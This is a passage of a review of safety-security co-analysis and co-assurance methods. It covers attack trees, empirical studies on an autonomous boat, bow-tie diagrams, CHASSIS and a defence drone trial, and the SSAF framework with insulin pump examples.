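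Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg also analysed an oil pipeline, measuring the attacker's effort by the expected time an attack would take. In the model, the pipeline has a 0.0021 probability of leaking within a year if nobody attacks it. An attacker who spends 346 units of time can raise this only to 0.004, and one who spends 541 can raise it to about 0.05. At 546 units a leak becomes certain. The 0.05 should give an operator little comfort, because few attackers who had spent 541 units would stop there. The jump to certainty occurs partly because an attack step in the model always succeeds once the attacker has spent the required time. An analyst can add a chance of failure to any step, but would then have to estimate that chance.

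Using the results only for comparison, as Pekaric and colleagues recommend, doesn't entirely solve the problem either. Suppose a system has two vulnerabilities, and attacks on them would succeed with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4. The usual OR formula gives 0.58. Kolb and colleagues explain that analysts using attack trees instead take the larger value, 0.4, because they assume the attacker will choose the better option. Fixing the worse vulnerability lowers both results to 0.3, which is an improvement of 0.28 by the first method but 0.1 by the second. An analyst who used the first method could therefore recommend this repair over another measure that would do more good.

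### The interaction itself

Even with perfect probabilities, a combined tree may not show how safety and security affect each other. The first version of Kolb and colleagues' survey, from June 2021, covered ten modelling methods and concluded that the exact nature of the interaction was "still ill-understood". They kept this conclusion when they extended the survey to 14 methods. By their count, only five, including attack-fault trees and BDMPs, could express all four relations between safety and security.

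A method that can express a conflict doesn't necessarily help to resolve it. Kolb and colleagues modelled the locked door in Event-B, a mathematical notation for proving that a design satisfies its requirements. They required the door to be open during a fire and closed during a burglary. The two requirements are compatible only if a fire and a burglary never happen at the same time, an assumption they call unrealistic, so the designer still has to choose which requirement takes priority.

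Later work fills some of the gaps. Kolb and colleagues wrote that nobody had studied trade-offs with Pareto fronts. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg has since done so, but for the attacker's costs and chance of success rather than for security risk and safety risk. Soltani and colleagues can show which faults and attacks a defence blocks, but in their examples no defence creates a new way for the system to fail, as a lock does in a fire. Podder and colleagues' Safety Graph comes closer for one kind of interaction, because it includes safety responses that give an attacker a new route. In 2025 Soltani and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the survey, still cited an updated version of it for the finding that no model precisely represents the interactions between safety and security.

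The examples were also small, with at most 24 gates per tree in the 2021 survey. SAFT-GT has since handled trees more than 30 times that size, but most of the added branches are known software vulnerabilities attached to a fault tree with nine gates. These branches can cover many more ways to make the drone lose messages, but they won't reveal a hazard that the safety expert left out.

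## Does joint analysis find more than separate analysis?

A fault tree covers only the hazards that somebody thought to include. An important claim for joint analysis is that safety and security specialists will overlook fewer hazards if they work together. This is plausible, since safety specialists know which failures would hurt people and security specialists know how an intruder could cause them. But joint analysis could also find less. Eames and Moffett warned in 1999 that merging the two analyses could leave developers with a poorer understanding of the system and hide the conflicts that merging them was meant to resolve.

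None of the six studies below directly tests whether joint analysis finds more than separate analysis. To do so, researchers could give several similar groups the same system and the same number of hours, then have the specialists work together in half of the groups and work apart in the other half, combining their lists at the end. Three of the studies compare joint methods with each other or with extended versions of themselves, two try out a joint method without a comparison, and one tests a safety technique on security problems alone.

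### Three methods on one boat

Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, applied FMVEA, then STPA with STPA-Sec, then CHASSIS to the Revolt, a three-metre, 257 kg scale model of a planned ship. Its developers intended it to become autonomous, but an operator still controlled it remotely at the time.

Torkildson and colleagues did the analyses themselves and recorded their hours. Excluding a separate step for identifying mitigations, FMVEA took 55 hours, STPA with STPA-Sec took 82, and CHASSIS took 82.5. Drawing the control structure for STPA took 30 hours by itself. They concluded that FMVEA can be quicker than the other two methods, but that the others can help analysts find more hazards.

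They don't say how many hazards each method found, so the second conclusion depends on their description of the kinds of hazards. FMVEA mostly produced failures of single components, such as a lost connection or a failed update. STPA produced hazards that arise between components or people. For example, an operator sets a route and launch position when the dock hasn't given permission because other ships are leaving at the same time. CHASSIS was better at finding problems with the order of operations, such as an operator starting work before completing the safety and security procedures while system delays make commands take effect too late.

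These differences are believable because they follow from how the methods work. An analyst who goes through a list of parts will tend to find broken parts. The claim about the number of hazards is weaker, because the three analyses differed in scope. FMVEA concentrated on the boat's embedded computer, STPA covered four kinds of command (position, speed, course and access to the boat's systems), and CHASSIS covered remote operation and monitoring. FMVEA might have found more hazards if the researchers had applied it to the whole boat.

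The order of the analyses also favoured the later methods, because the researchers had already spent well over 100 hours studying the boat when they started on CHASSIS. They acknowledge that the different inputs make direct comparison difficult and that their lists of hazards may be incomplete, but they don't discuss this learning effect.

*A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method* avoids the problem by using two independent teams, one for each method, to analyse a conceptual autonomous ship, so neither team could learn from the other's analysis. However, with only one team per method, a difference in results could come from the people rather than the method. Both methods analyse safety and security jointly, so even a clear win for one wouldn't show whether joint analysis is better than separate analysis.

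### Putting security first

STPA-Sec had missed some threats to the Revolt's data, even though the researchers had listed "loss of information" among the outcomes to prevent. In *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019), they studied the boat again to find out which security technique would best fill the gaps in STPA-Sec, and whether they would find more safety risks by analysing security first.

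For the first question, they added five techniques to STPA-Sec and counted the threats that each one revealed beyond those from STPA-Sec alone.

| Added technique | What it describes | Extra threats found |
|---|---|---|
| Data flow diagram | Where data enter the system, move and stay | 5 |
| Misuse cases | What an attacker could do with the system's functions | 2 |
| Attack tree | The different ways to reach one attack goal | 1 |
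| Business Process Modelling Notation | The steps in a piece of work | 1 |
| Socio-Technical Security modelling language | People's goals and the information they exchange | 0 |

Most of the five threats found using the data flow diagram concerned missing encryption between components. The business process model showed that a malicious operator could install a program that records what people type (a keylogger) to learn how the boat manoeuvred and what cargo it carried.

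These results weaken the case that a joint method can replace separate security work. The extra threats came from ordinary security techniques that a security team could have used on its own. A separate security analysis might therefore have found threats that the joint method missed, although it might also have missed some that STPA-Sec found. Nobody carried out the separate analysis, so we don't know which analysis would have found more threats.

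For the second question, Torkildson and colleagues drew a data flow diagram and looked for threats before they identified unsafe commands. They found four more needs for secure communication than in the 2018 analysis, including encrypted messages between the boat's main computer and its microcontrollers, and encrypted messages from sensors such as video cameras. They concluded that analysing security first identifies more safety risks.

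The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. The security-first analysis used a data flow diagram, but the 2018 analysis didn't. The researchers had just found that adding this diagram to STPA-Sec revealed missing encryption, even with the order unchanged. They were also analysing the same boat for a second time. The four additional needs could therefore result from the new order, the new diagram or greater familiarity with the boat. Neglecting these communication needs might lead to an unsafe command, but the researchers don't give a count of the unsafe commands themselves.

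There is still good reason to think the order of the work could make a difference. The diagram that the researchers derived from the finished control structure contained only the data flows that mattered for control, but when they started with security they also included connections such as the boat's 4G link, which is easy to leave out of a control diagram. A fairer test would give several new teams the same diagramming technique and vary only the order.

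### Experts and students

*An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security* (Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues, 2019) had more participants. A bow-tie diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, possible causes on the left and possible consequences on the right. Analysts add preventive barriers, which stop a cause from leading to the event, and reactive barriers, which limit the consequences. Companies have used these diagrams to manage accident risks since the 1970s, and the researchers wanted to know whether they also suited security.

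The unwanted event was cheating in a university exam that students take on their own laptops. Three security experts each worked on it alone for about an hour. About 30 master's students, who had just had a short introduction to the technique, worked in small teams for about half an hour and handed in 13 diagrams.

| | Experts | Students | Found by both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average threats per diagram | 6 | 3.8 | |
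| Different threats in total | 12 | 14 | 7 |
| Different consequences in total | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Different preventive barriers in total | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Different reactive barriers in total | 4 | 3 | 0 |

An expert's diagram was usually fuller than a student team's, but the students as a group found about as much as the experts. The experts concentrated on technical threats, while the students included more traditional ways of cheating. The students' most common threat was a hidden paper note, which appeared in six of the 13 diagrams.

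With three experts, one person can change the averages considerably. One expert forgot to add any barriers, so the group averaged 5.3 preventive barriers, while the other two experts averaged 8. The experts also had twice as long as the students. Meland and colleagues call the study a quasi-experiment because they couldn't assign people to the two groups at random.

The overlap between the lists gives a rough idea of how much both groups missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. The same calculation for the threats gives

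total ≈ 12 × 14 / 7 = 24

The two groups found 12 + 14 − 7 = 19 different threats, and both may have missed about five more. The formula assumes that the groups worked independently and that every threat is equally easy to find. Some threats are obvious and appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. The researchers also had to merge some entries before they could compare the lists, so the figure is only illustrative. It still suggests that neither list was close to complete, even for a familiar event in a single room.

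Meland and colleagues recommend that security experts and end users both contribute to such diagrams, and the small overlap supports this. But the experts and students worked separately, and the combined list of 19 threats came from merging their results. The experiment therefore supports consulting different kinds of people, but provides little evidence about whether they need to work together.

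The experiment also provides little evidence about safety. The researchers wanted to include safety but couldn't find a suitable case that the students knew well enough. They nevertheless conclude that their results "go a long way" towards verifying that bow-tie diagrams suit both safety and security. The experiment supports this claim for security, but the support for safety comes from the technique's long use in industry. Neither the experiment nor the industrial use shows that the diagrams help analysts find interactions between safety and security.

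### CHASSIS in two companies

In *Combined Assessment of Software Safety and Security Requirements*, Raspotnig, Karpati and Opdahl (2018) tried CHASSIS with engineers from two companies that supply air traffic management systems, whereas the participants in the other studies of joint analysis were researchers or a hired supplier. Two engineers analysed a radio system, and three analysed a system for controlling runway lights. All five had long experience in the IT industry and had carried out safety assessments, but they had less experience of security.

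In an addendum to the paper, Raspotnig and colleagues describe how a finding about safety helped with security. The radio engineers began with accidents and identified "double transmission", in which a pilot and an air traffic controller speak on the same channel at once. The controller may not realise that the pilot has missed a safety instruction, and two aircraft could end up on a collision course. When the engineers turned to security, they saw that an attacker could cause double transmissions deliberately and repeatedly, and that a measure for detecting accidental ones could help to detect the attack.

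This is the clearest example in these studies of how joint analysis might find more. A security specialist who had never heard of double transmission would have had to discover it independently. But a specialist who had read the safety team's report could have made the same connection, and the study didn't include such a specialist.

Raspotnig and colleagues conclude that handling safety and security together is beneficial because people can reuse techniques and knowledge. The times they recorded only partly support the idea that this saves effort. In the radio case, the safety assessment took 64 minutes and the security assessment about 35, but the engineers skipped a table in the security assessment that had taken 27 minutes in the safety assessment. The first diagram, which they drew in both assessments, took 17 minutes for safety and 23 for security, although the addendum describes the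 security one as faster.

The runway lights case looks better, because the engineers drew the same two types of diagram in both assessments, taking about 59 minutes for safety and less than 30 for security. Practice could explain much of the difference, since both companies assessed safety first. To separate the effect of practice from that of reusing knowledge, the researchers would have needed another company that started with security, or a group that practised CHASSIS on an unrelated system beforehand.

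Four of the five engineers filled in a questionnaire afterwards. They agreed most strongly that CHASSIS helped people discuss the system and reach a common understanding of it. One doubted that it was better at finding risks than ordinary failure mode and effects analysis, and objected that nothing in the method seemed to ensure that a team would find every risk. The two radio engineers worried that diagrams of complicated systems could become too complex.

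In the questionnaire, Raspotnig and colleagues also made the only direct comparison between joint and separate work, asking whether a combined assessment is more complex than two separate ones merged at the end. Two engineers answered and both disagreed, but they had never tried the separate version, and the researchers hadn't had time to introduce the topic. The researchers had also invented CHASSIS and led much of the discussion, so participants may have been too polite to criticise it. Like the workshop on SAFT-GT, the questionnaire shows that people with relevant experience found an idea reasonable, which helps in deciding what to test next.

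### A British defence trial

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) added a third discipline, human factors, the study of how people use a system and make mistakes with it. Dstl hired a supplier to build a tool for analysing security, safety and human factors together, and published the results in *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025). The supplier extended the open-source program CAIRIS so that analysts could link tasks, failures, hazards, security risks and requirements in one model. The tool also had to support STPA.

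Dstl then set the supplier an invented problem. A planned drone called Pandora would carry ammunition, batteries and medicine to military units, and the supplier had to specify a software plugin that let soldiers track the deliveries on ordinary mobile devices. Dstl wrote the case so that the supplier couldn't choose a convenient one. The supplier had a month but spent only about a week. Its specification contained 16 user requirements, 23 for safety and human factors together, and eight for security. It also listed 10 key requirements, which Dstl had told the supplier to draw from the individual ones, so adding the four figures would probably count some requirements twice.

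Dstl had prepared a list of considerations that a good specification should cover, sorted under the headings the armed forces use to plan a new capability. Coverage was 100 per cent for organisation, 69 for equipment, 56 for information, 50 each for training, personnel and logistics, and 0 for concepts and doctrine. Infrastructure didn't apply. The advisory says that coverage could have been much higher with better access to defence expertise, better time management and more checking, but Dstl didn't repeat the exercise to test this.

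A list written in advance is a strength, because the other studies had nothing similar to compare their findings with. But Dstl's list wasn't a list of hazards, so the score falls if the analysis misses a point about military doctrine and doesn't rise if it finds an unexpected way the plugin could get someone killed. The percentages also don't show how well the supplier dealt with each point. Organisation scored 100 per cent because one requirement made delivery information visible to operators, even though the specification didn't say whether these were British or allied operators.

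Many of the requirements concerned the wider system instead of the plugin. One was that the drone must detect false GPS signals and check its route, and another was that sensitive data must be wiped if the enemy captures the device. Strictly, these are errors, because the plugin's developers can't make the drone detect false signals. But the requirements could still prevent the loss of a drone if they reach its designers.

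The advisory's first recommendation is therefore to pass such requirements on, together with the analysis behind them. The other four also respond to difficulties in the trial:

- Engineers should treat a premature solution as a chance to ask what the users need. The supplier had specified a particular strength of encryption before anyone had decided how the plugin would communicate.
- Links between requirements and the supporting analysis should be consistent in the software and in the printed document. One engineer couldn't use the tool and, under time pressure, the team put that engineer's contributions straight into the document. Some of the failures listed there didn't match those in the model.
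- Project leaders should state what expertise the work needs. The supplier's team was sometimes confused about what security and human factors experts meant by "risk".
- The tools should include the project team's own quality checks, because a mistake at one step can affect everything that follows.

This shows that a shared tool doesn't guarantee a shared understanding. The *Cyber Security Advisory* also says the result demonstrates potential gains in productivity and cost efficiency. But Dstl didn't have a second team specify the plugin using separate analyses, so there is no cost or output to compare with the supplier's week of work.

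### Are more findings better?

Counting findings is a poor way to score the results, even in a study with the right comparison. The four communication needs from the second boat study could have been written as a single requirement to encrypt all messages between components. Listing them separately raises the count without making the boat safer. Meland and colleagues had the same problem when two of the experts' threats, communication over WiFi and over Bluetooth, matched a single threat in the students' diagrams.

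A count of findings also doesn't measure how useful they are. Meland and colleagues compared their results with an earlier exercise in which students and the same three experts drew misuse cases for an online shop. About 62 students identified 48 kinds of misuse, including 17 of the experts' 18. But the experts' diagrams contained an average of 8.7 security measures each, compared with 1.2 in the students', so a shop owner deciding what to do next would have learned more from an expert's diagram.

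Somebody also has to judge whether a finding is correct and how serious it is. In the boat studies, the people who judged the findings had also produced them and knew which result would support their proposal. This could matter even if they were honest, since an analyst who expects a new technique to reveal more threats may look harder when using it. Researchers could reduce the problem by giving the lists of findings to independent specialists who don't know which method produced each list.

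The independent specialists still couldn't say what proportion of the hazards each team had found, because nobody has a complete list for a real system. Torkildson and colleagues planned to check their results against the boat's later performance and incidents. This would eventually reveal some missed hazards, but a serious attack on a small test boat might never happen. Researchers could get an answer sooner by planting known flaws in a design and counting how many each team finds, although success with planted flaws may not carry over to unexpected ones.

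Language models could make repeated trials much cheaper, because a researcher can run the same analysis many times without hiring new engineers. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) is about language models that perform hazard analysis with STPA and check their own results, and it cites an earlier case study that used ChatGPT for STPA. A model can produce a longer list of findings whenever asked, so the number of findings would be an even worse measure for models than for people. A model checking its own work may also miss the same things it missed the first time.

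## Should there be one assurance process or two that exchange information?

Nobody has yet shown whether safety and security specialists find more hazards by working together than separately, but a manufacturer still has to decide how to organise them. It could have one team handle both in a single process, or keep two teams that exchange information at agreed points. The decision affects both the analysis and the assurance case.

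### The case for one process

Young and Leveson start from the premise that safety and security both try to prevent losses and can both do so by controlling how a system behaves. The dose limit on the hospital pump, for example, serves both, so separate studies of the pump would repeat some of the work.

Separation also has a disadvantage. Johnson and Kelly, who oppose full unification, accept that teams with little contact discover their conflicts late in development, when changes are expensive. A single team doesn't need to schedule exchanges of information, since the same people do both kinds of work. The basic safety and security procedures are also similar. Johnson points out that AAMI TIR57, the security guidance for medical devices, takes its process from the safety standard ISO 14971.

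### The case for two linked processes

Johnson and Kelly prefer two processes with synchronisation points, partly because the professions work differently. Safety engineers value openness, and a safety case has to show a regulator why the system is acceptable, while security engineers may treat secrecy as a legitimate protection. A full safety case could guide an attacker to the system's weak points, so a company that kept a single file for both safety and security would have to restrict who could read it or leave things out.

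Staffing is another reason. Safety teams are often well established and fairly large, while security teams are small and short of qualified people, a shortage Johnson (2021) also mentions in a talk on co-assurance. A method such as SAHARA, which brings both groups together, may have to wait until a security engineer is free. Johnson and Kelly also doubt that specialists in one discipline can judge how a decision affects the other. People who know little about security may be overconfident about a safety argument because they can't see what is missing from it.

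Johnson weakens the staffing argument for separation by acknowledging that two linked processes still need people who understand both disciplines. Separation saves security engineers some meetings but doesn't remove the need for these skills, which are the scarcest. Johnson and Kelly also say that industry has not widely adopted any unified method because unification is unrealistic. But their own framework was only a proposal when they wrote, so adoption gave no reason to prefer either approach. Most of their examples concern the shortcomings of particular methods of analysis, which a single team could reduce by using several methods.

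The two positions can be combined. Johnson includes STPA-Sec among the methods that separate teams could use at a synchronisation point. Young and Leveson's argument is strongest early in a project, when engineers are deciding which losses to prevent and which controls they need. Johnson and Kelly's argument is strongest later, when the two teams have to produce different evidence for different readers and respond to changes at different speeds.

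### Four differences in practice

*Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly, 2020) compares the safety standard IEC 61508 with two security standards, ISO 27005 and the Common Criteria. It identifies four differences likely to cause problems when the two disciplines interact.

The most basic difference between safety and security is in how engineers decide which risks are acceptable. Safety engineers are conservative because safety failures kill and injure people. In most systems, security engineers weigh a risk against the benefits of taking it, and security standards set no universal level of acceptable risk. A hospital might accept a small risk of leaked appointment times in return for a convenient booking system, but it would be reluctant to accept a risk of overdoses for the same reason. This difference may shrink, since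 regulators have started to define acceptable levels of security risk now that incidents affect more of society.

Rigour differs between safety and security because safety engineers can usually set strict limits on where and how a system operates, and make an argument about the whole system. Security engineers can't set limits on an attacker, so they tend to seek rigorous evidence about components under stated assumptions. For a hospital pump, they might show that the radio module rejects every unsigned message. That evidence helps the safety team only if somebody checks that every dose command passes through the module.

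Of the differences between safety and security, the pace of change affects daily work most. Safety engineers expect a safety case to remain valid until the system or its use changes significantly, while a security argument has to remain valid as new vulnerabilities are discovered. However, repairs can take years. In 2013, six years after the Aurora test, only two suppliers of protective relays offered a device to prevent the attack it demonstrated. Johnson attributes such delays partly to the need to recertify a safety-related system after a significant change.

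Safety and security engineers also respond differently to complexity. Safety engineers don't see a large number of components as a problem in itself if they understand how the components behave. Security engineers see every extra component as something else to defend, and even a backup controller of a different design may have vulnerabilities of its own.

Johnson and colleagues inferred these tendencies from three documents and did not measure how teams behave. The security staff of a nuclear plant, for example, may be at least as cautious as its safety staff. The differences are still a reason to keep some procedures separate, because a shared schedule that suits the safety case would be too slow for security patches.

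### How an adversary upsets a safety estimate

An adversary can make a safety estimate wrong in two ways. Suppose a manufacturer estimates that its pumps will cause one overdose a year per 100,000 pumps. Its engineers think the true figure could be anywhere from 0.3 to 3, and the company accepts anything below 10. The pump is therefore acceptable even at the top of the range.

An intruder may raise the true risk without anyone noticing. If attacks raise it to 20 while the manufacturer still estimates 1, the safety case is wrong. Or the engineers may know that attacks are possible but not how often they will happen. Their best estimate might stay at 1 while the plausible range widens to between 0.1 and 50. They can then no longer claim that the risk is acceptable, even if nobody ever attacks a pump.

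To correct an underestimated risk, the manufacturer needs a better account of what can cause an overdose. It can also compare its estimate with operating data, where these exist. A wide range may instead come from an untrained analyst or a poor process, which a more detailed fault tree won't correct. Johnson and colleagues say that most technical methods address only the underestimated risk. Their framework (SSAF) has a technical risk model for that problem and a socio-technical model for the uncertainty.

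### The five steps of the technical risk model

The two teams work together at the beginning, separate to do their own analysis, and then meet again to connect the results.

| Step | Who does it | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree on goals, terms and synchronisation points | Both teams together | A shared dictionary, and a list of what each team needs to know and when |
| 2. Model the assurance process | Each team separately | A plan showing the inputs and outputs of each task, with any gaps |
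| 3. Model the assurance argument | Each team separately | Claims connected to the evidence for them |
| 4. Link the findings | Both teams together | A causal model that connects safety and security conditions |
| 5. Update the model | Both teams, throughout the system's life | Revised links and arguments |

The dictionary can contain two definitions of the same word, such as "likelihood". Safety engineers may base the likelihood of a failure on service records from similar devices, whereas security engineers may base the likelihood of an attack on a subjective judgement about an attacker. A single definition would hide this difference. The teams only need to understand how the two meanings are related before they exchange numbers.

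They also have to decide how many synchronisation points they need. The medical guidance contains three, which Johnson regards as a minimum. She would add others, for instance when a security control might contribute to a hazard or a safety requirement might create a vulnerability. The right number depends on the regulator's demands, the available staff and which analyses rely on each other's results. The teams don't have to be at the same stage, so the safety team can start months earlier and leave a marked gap for the security findings.

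A useful synchronisation point for the hospital pump might be that, before changing how the workstation authenticates commands, the security team tells the safety team the longest delay the change could add. The safety team then knows when to expect the information and what to check it against. A vague agreement to "keep security informed" wouldn't be much use because it lacks these details.

### Linking conditions

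Each link in the causal model connects one or more source conditions to one or more target conditions. A condition can be a hazard, a failure, a vulnerability or an attack, and a phrase such as "contributes to" describes the relationship. Some links form a simple sequence, and some have several contributing causes. In others, called emergent links, the outcome appears only when all the conditions are present, and nobody can say how much each condition contributed. Emergent links capture the most detail but take the most expertise to work out.

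Johnson illustrates how links are used with a real insulin pump, the Animas OneTouch Ping. Three of its vulnerabilities became public in October 2016. The pump and its remote control exchanged unencrypted messages, and the pairing between them was weak, so an attacker nearby could trigger a dose. The messages also had no time stamps or sequence numbers, so an attacker could record a genuine command and replay it.

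In Johnson's model, the unencrypted messages lead to the attack step "attacker executes wireless command", which leads to malicious commands in the safety team's fault tree, and these lead to an excessive dose. The fault tree was the evidence for a claim that the manufacturer had dealt with excessive doses, so the safety team can follow the links to the claim that has lost its support. The team still has to decide what to do about it, but doesn't have to search the whole safety case.

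The example was easier than many real cases would be, because the fault tree already contained an event for malicious commands. If the safety team had considered only accidents, the tree would have had no obvious place for the security team's finding.

Johnson also collected 12 patterns of links from existing methods. Nine run from security to safety, such as a vulnerability that contributes to a hazard. Two represent trade-offs between requirements, one in each direction. Only one runs from safety to security, where the harm an attack could cause gives somebody a motive to carry it out. The framework can represent effects in both directions, but it offers users much less help with the effects of safety on security.

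### Interface analysis

At a synchronisation point, the teams need a procedure for finding out what their work does to each other's. Interface analysis is the systematic study of what each discipline's findings, controls and changes do to the other's. The steps that Johnson suggests for linking can serve as such a procedure:

1. List the interactions that could matter.
2. Sort them into conflicts, potential conflicts and cases with no conflict.
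3. Choose a suitable kind of link for each.
4. Add the links to the model.
5. Connect each link to a claim in the co-assurance argument.
6. Look for ways to remove or reduce the risk.
7. Repeat the work at every synchronisation point.

Suppose the security team proposes that a hospital pump should accept commands only from workstations with a current digital certificate. The safety team asks what happens when a certificate expires during the night. The proposal conflicts with safety because the pump would then reject an order to lower the dose, which could lead to an overdose. One solution is to require a valid certificate for increases but not for decreases. An intruder could then cut off a patient's pain relief, so the teams would have to analyse the new rule too. They might accept it if the pump sounded an alarm whenever it received an unauthenticated decrease.

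The top claim in a co-assurance argument is that the teams have acceptably managed the interaction risks, with a smaller claim for each risk. The safety case and the security argument remain separate documents and supply the background. This keeps the co-assurance argument fairly short, but it is only as complete as the list from the first step.

To help people complete that list, Johnson sorts conditions by properties such as timing, trust and use of resources, and provides questions to ask about each. She tried this on a published list of hazards for an infusion pump and a separate list of threats, linking hazards and threats that shared a property. Malware alone was linked to five hazards. Three of the interaction risks she found were missing from the guidance that supplied the threats. One was that malware could block access to patients' histories, which might turn a moderate hazard into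 a major one because staff often can't treat a patient without that history. Another was that a low battery could encourage an attacker to disrupt many connected pumps at once.

This shows that the method can prompt new ideas, but Johnson both designed the method and judged the results. The guidance didn't claim to be complete, so someone who read it for an hour without the method might also have found something to add.

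In summer 2019 Johnson and two undergraduate interns tried the ideas on an autonomous infusion pump for a British hospital. One intern drew routes an attacker might take and connected them to hazards in the pump's safety case. All four routes in Johnson's thesis could lead to incorrect treatment. The trial was closer to real work, but the intern followed the framework only loosely and most of the findings are confidential.

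### Confidence and the assurance surface

Even a tidy causal model can be wrong if an analyst is incompetent or a message arrives late. The socio-technical model covers such problems under five headings: structure, process, people, tools and concepts. The concepts heading covers misunderstandings, such as when two teams use "risk" to mean different things.

Primary confidence concerns anything that directly affects the technical argument, such as whether the analysts are competent and their method suits the task. For the pump, this includes whether the analysts understand radio attacks. Secondary confidence concerns influences on those factors, such as whether the company gives the analysts enough time and a clear deadline for reporting problems. If they miss an attack because their manager cancelled a meeting, retraining them won't solve the problem.

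Johnson and colleagues combine the technical and human factors in what they call the assurance surface, which is all the ways that uncertainty can pass between the two disciplines. The name comes from the attack surface, a security term for all the places where an attacker could try to get in. An outdated diagram of the pump or an unanswered email could be part of the assurance surface. Because uncertainty can pass in so many ways, Johnson and colleagues recommend a combination of methods instead of a single technique.

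The idea is useful as a prompt, especially for people who expect a better diagram to be enough. But a company cannot measure its "coverage" of the assurance surface, because nobody can list every possible source of uncertainty, so two companies could both claim good coverage and have very different gaps.

### From 48 requirements to four states

Johnson and colleagues demonstrated the technical risk model on 27 software design requirements from IEC 61508 and 21 security requirements from the Common Criteria. These form 567 possible safety-security pairs, too many to discuss individually, so they sorted the requirements into seven categories and linked those in the same category. The category for resource use and timing, for example, included a safety requirement for a guaranteed maximum time and a security requirement for reliable time stamps.

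They then grouped the categories into states that would make sense to a safety engineer.

| State | Safety requirements violated | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | None | None |
| S1 | Resources and timing | Resource use; timing |
| S2 | Failure behaviour | Failure behaviour; failure detection; recovery |
| S3 | Communication | Communication; trust |

An operator enters which class of security requirement has been violated, and a Bayesian network calculates the probability of states S1, S2 and S3.

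The following figures are invented, and the network has only one link at each stage. Suppose an attacker prevents the system from allocating computing time properly. If that happens, there is a 0.6 probability that a safety task will exceed its maximum time. Otherwise the probability is 0.05. If the task runs late, the probability of state S1 is 0.9, and if it doesn't, the probability is 0.02. Then

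P(S1 | security failure) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.02 ≈ 0.55

P(S1 | no security failure) = 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02 ≈ 0.06

The safety engineer learns that a timing problem has become about nine times as likely, without having to understand the security requirement, and can then look up how to return the system to S0. Johnson and colleagues think this would be most useful in operation, when security failures can arrive quickly, although designers could also use it to see which failures matter most.

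### What the case study leaves out

The links depend on judgement. Johnson and colleagues chose the categories using their expertise and grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers build categories from data and record their reasons. Other people can use these records to challenge a link, but a documented link can still be wrong. Giving the same 48 requirements to several independent teams would show whether they produce similar categories.

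The network also does not model time. It would give the same result whether contact with a pump was lost for two seconds, which may be harmless, or for ten minutes, which may not be. Johnson and colleagues suggest using another method alongside it for questions of timing.

The four states are also very simple. An attack could disrupt timing and communication together, but the table has no state for that. Representing every combination of the three kinds of violation would take 2³ = 8 states, and doing the same for the 27 safety requirements would take more than 134 million. Johnson and colleagues kept the number small so that people could understand the model. They acknowledge that a real system may not return to S0 as easily as the diagram implies.

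The states shouldn't determine how urgently a team responds, either. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a violation of availability in S2 is probably more worrying than a violation of confidentiality in S3. But S3 also includes failures of trust, such as a forged dose command, which could be more dangerous for a patient than a pump that stops and sounds an alarm.

Johnson and colleagues didn't try the model in an industrial project, and they say that without doing so it is hard to show that the framework handles the four differences between the disciplines. They describe SSAF as the only framework, apart from some emerging standards, in which effects can pass in both directions. The case study covers only the effects of security on safety.

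Johnson's thesis contains a broader evaluation, with case studies on nuclear assessment principles, railway signalling and forensics. She concludes that a partial evaluation found "some utility" in the framework for modelling relationships and identifying human and organisational gaps. Her hypothesis was that the framework leads to a more robust argument, so even a completely successful evaluation would not show whether it reduces risk or harm to people.

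### The Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance

The framework has since moved from research into professional guidance. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a non-profit body for people who work in system safety, published *Security Informed Safety* in March 2025. This guidance uses the framework to structure a co-assurance case. It extends the technical principles in an earlier code of practice from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, because engineers had principles to follow but little advice on how to organise the argument.

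Some of the hardest parts are unfinished. According to the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Security Informed Safety Working Group* page, members were still working in 2025 on how to evaluate risks that involve both disciplines, including trade-offs between them, and had paused a project to map the two vocabularies. The framework's first step includes a shared dictionary, so for now each company has to write much of its own.

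Vankeirsbilck's *Co-assuring Security and Safety during software Development* similarly recommends that teams identify where their assessments interact and state how confident they are in the results. A safety team could follow this advice by giving the security team its HAZOP findings with a note on which parts of the system the study covered least well.

Published guidance doesn't show that many companies follow it. In November 2025 the *Cyber Security Advisory* noted growing interest in co-assurance, including at the Club, but said this had not yet produced useful tools and practice for UK defence's Secure by Design approach. The defence trial also showed that a shared tool doesn't remove the need for synchronisation. Most activities in the trial's process had one lead specialist, with others contributing. Some requirements seem to have gone unnoticed because several people were adding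 to the model at once, and the supplier acknowledged that its management activities could have been clearer.

Given this evidence, a small company whose engineers know both subjects could reasonably use one process. It would gain little from formal meetings between people who already work together. A large manufacturer with separate specialists and frequent security updates has better reasons to keep two. It should set aside resources for the links between them, since Johnson warns that these add work and documents to the teams' existing load.

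### Who decides when the teams disagree?

Neither one process nor two will automatically settle conflicts between safety and security, because people in a single team can disagree, and separate teams can want different things even when they share information perfectly. SSAF has no formula for ranking a safety risk against a security risk, but one of its example claims is that the company has given somebody the responsibility and authority to manage interactions between safety and security.

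Johnson and colleagues expect this to create a new role, similar to a systems integrator, for maintaining the co-assurance argument and making sure the necessary work gets done. That role doesn't necessarily include the power to delay a product, so the company should say whether the coordinator can make the final decision or has to take it to a senior manager. The decision should rest with someone responsible for the whole product, because a team responsible for only safety or only security has little reason to compromise for the other.

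Giving safety automatic priority is simpler, and Johnson and Kelly note that safety often takes precedence in safety-critical systems. This works well when a security control could directly injure someone and there is a harmless alternative, as with the lock on the ship's engine room. It works less well when poor security could also endanger people. For example, a safety team that blocks every untested patch to protect patients from software faults may leave them exposed to an attack.

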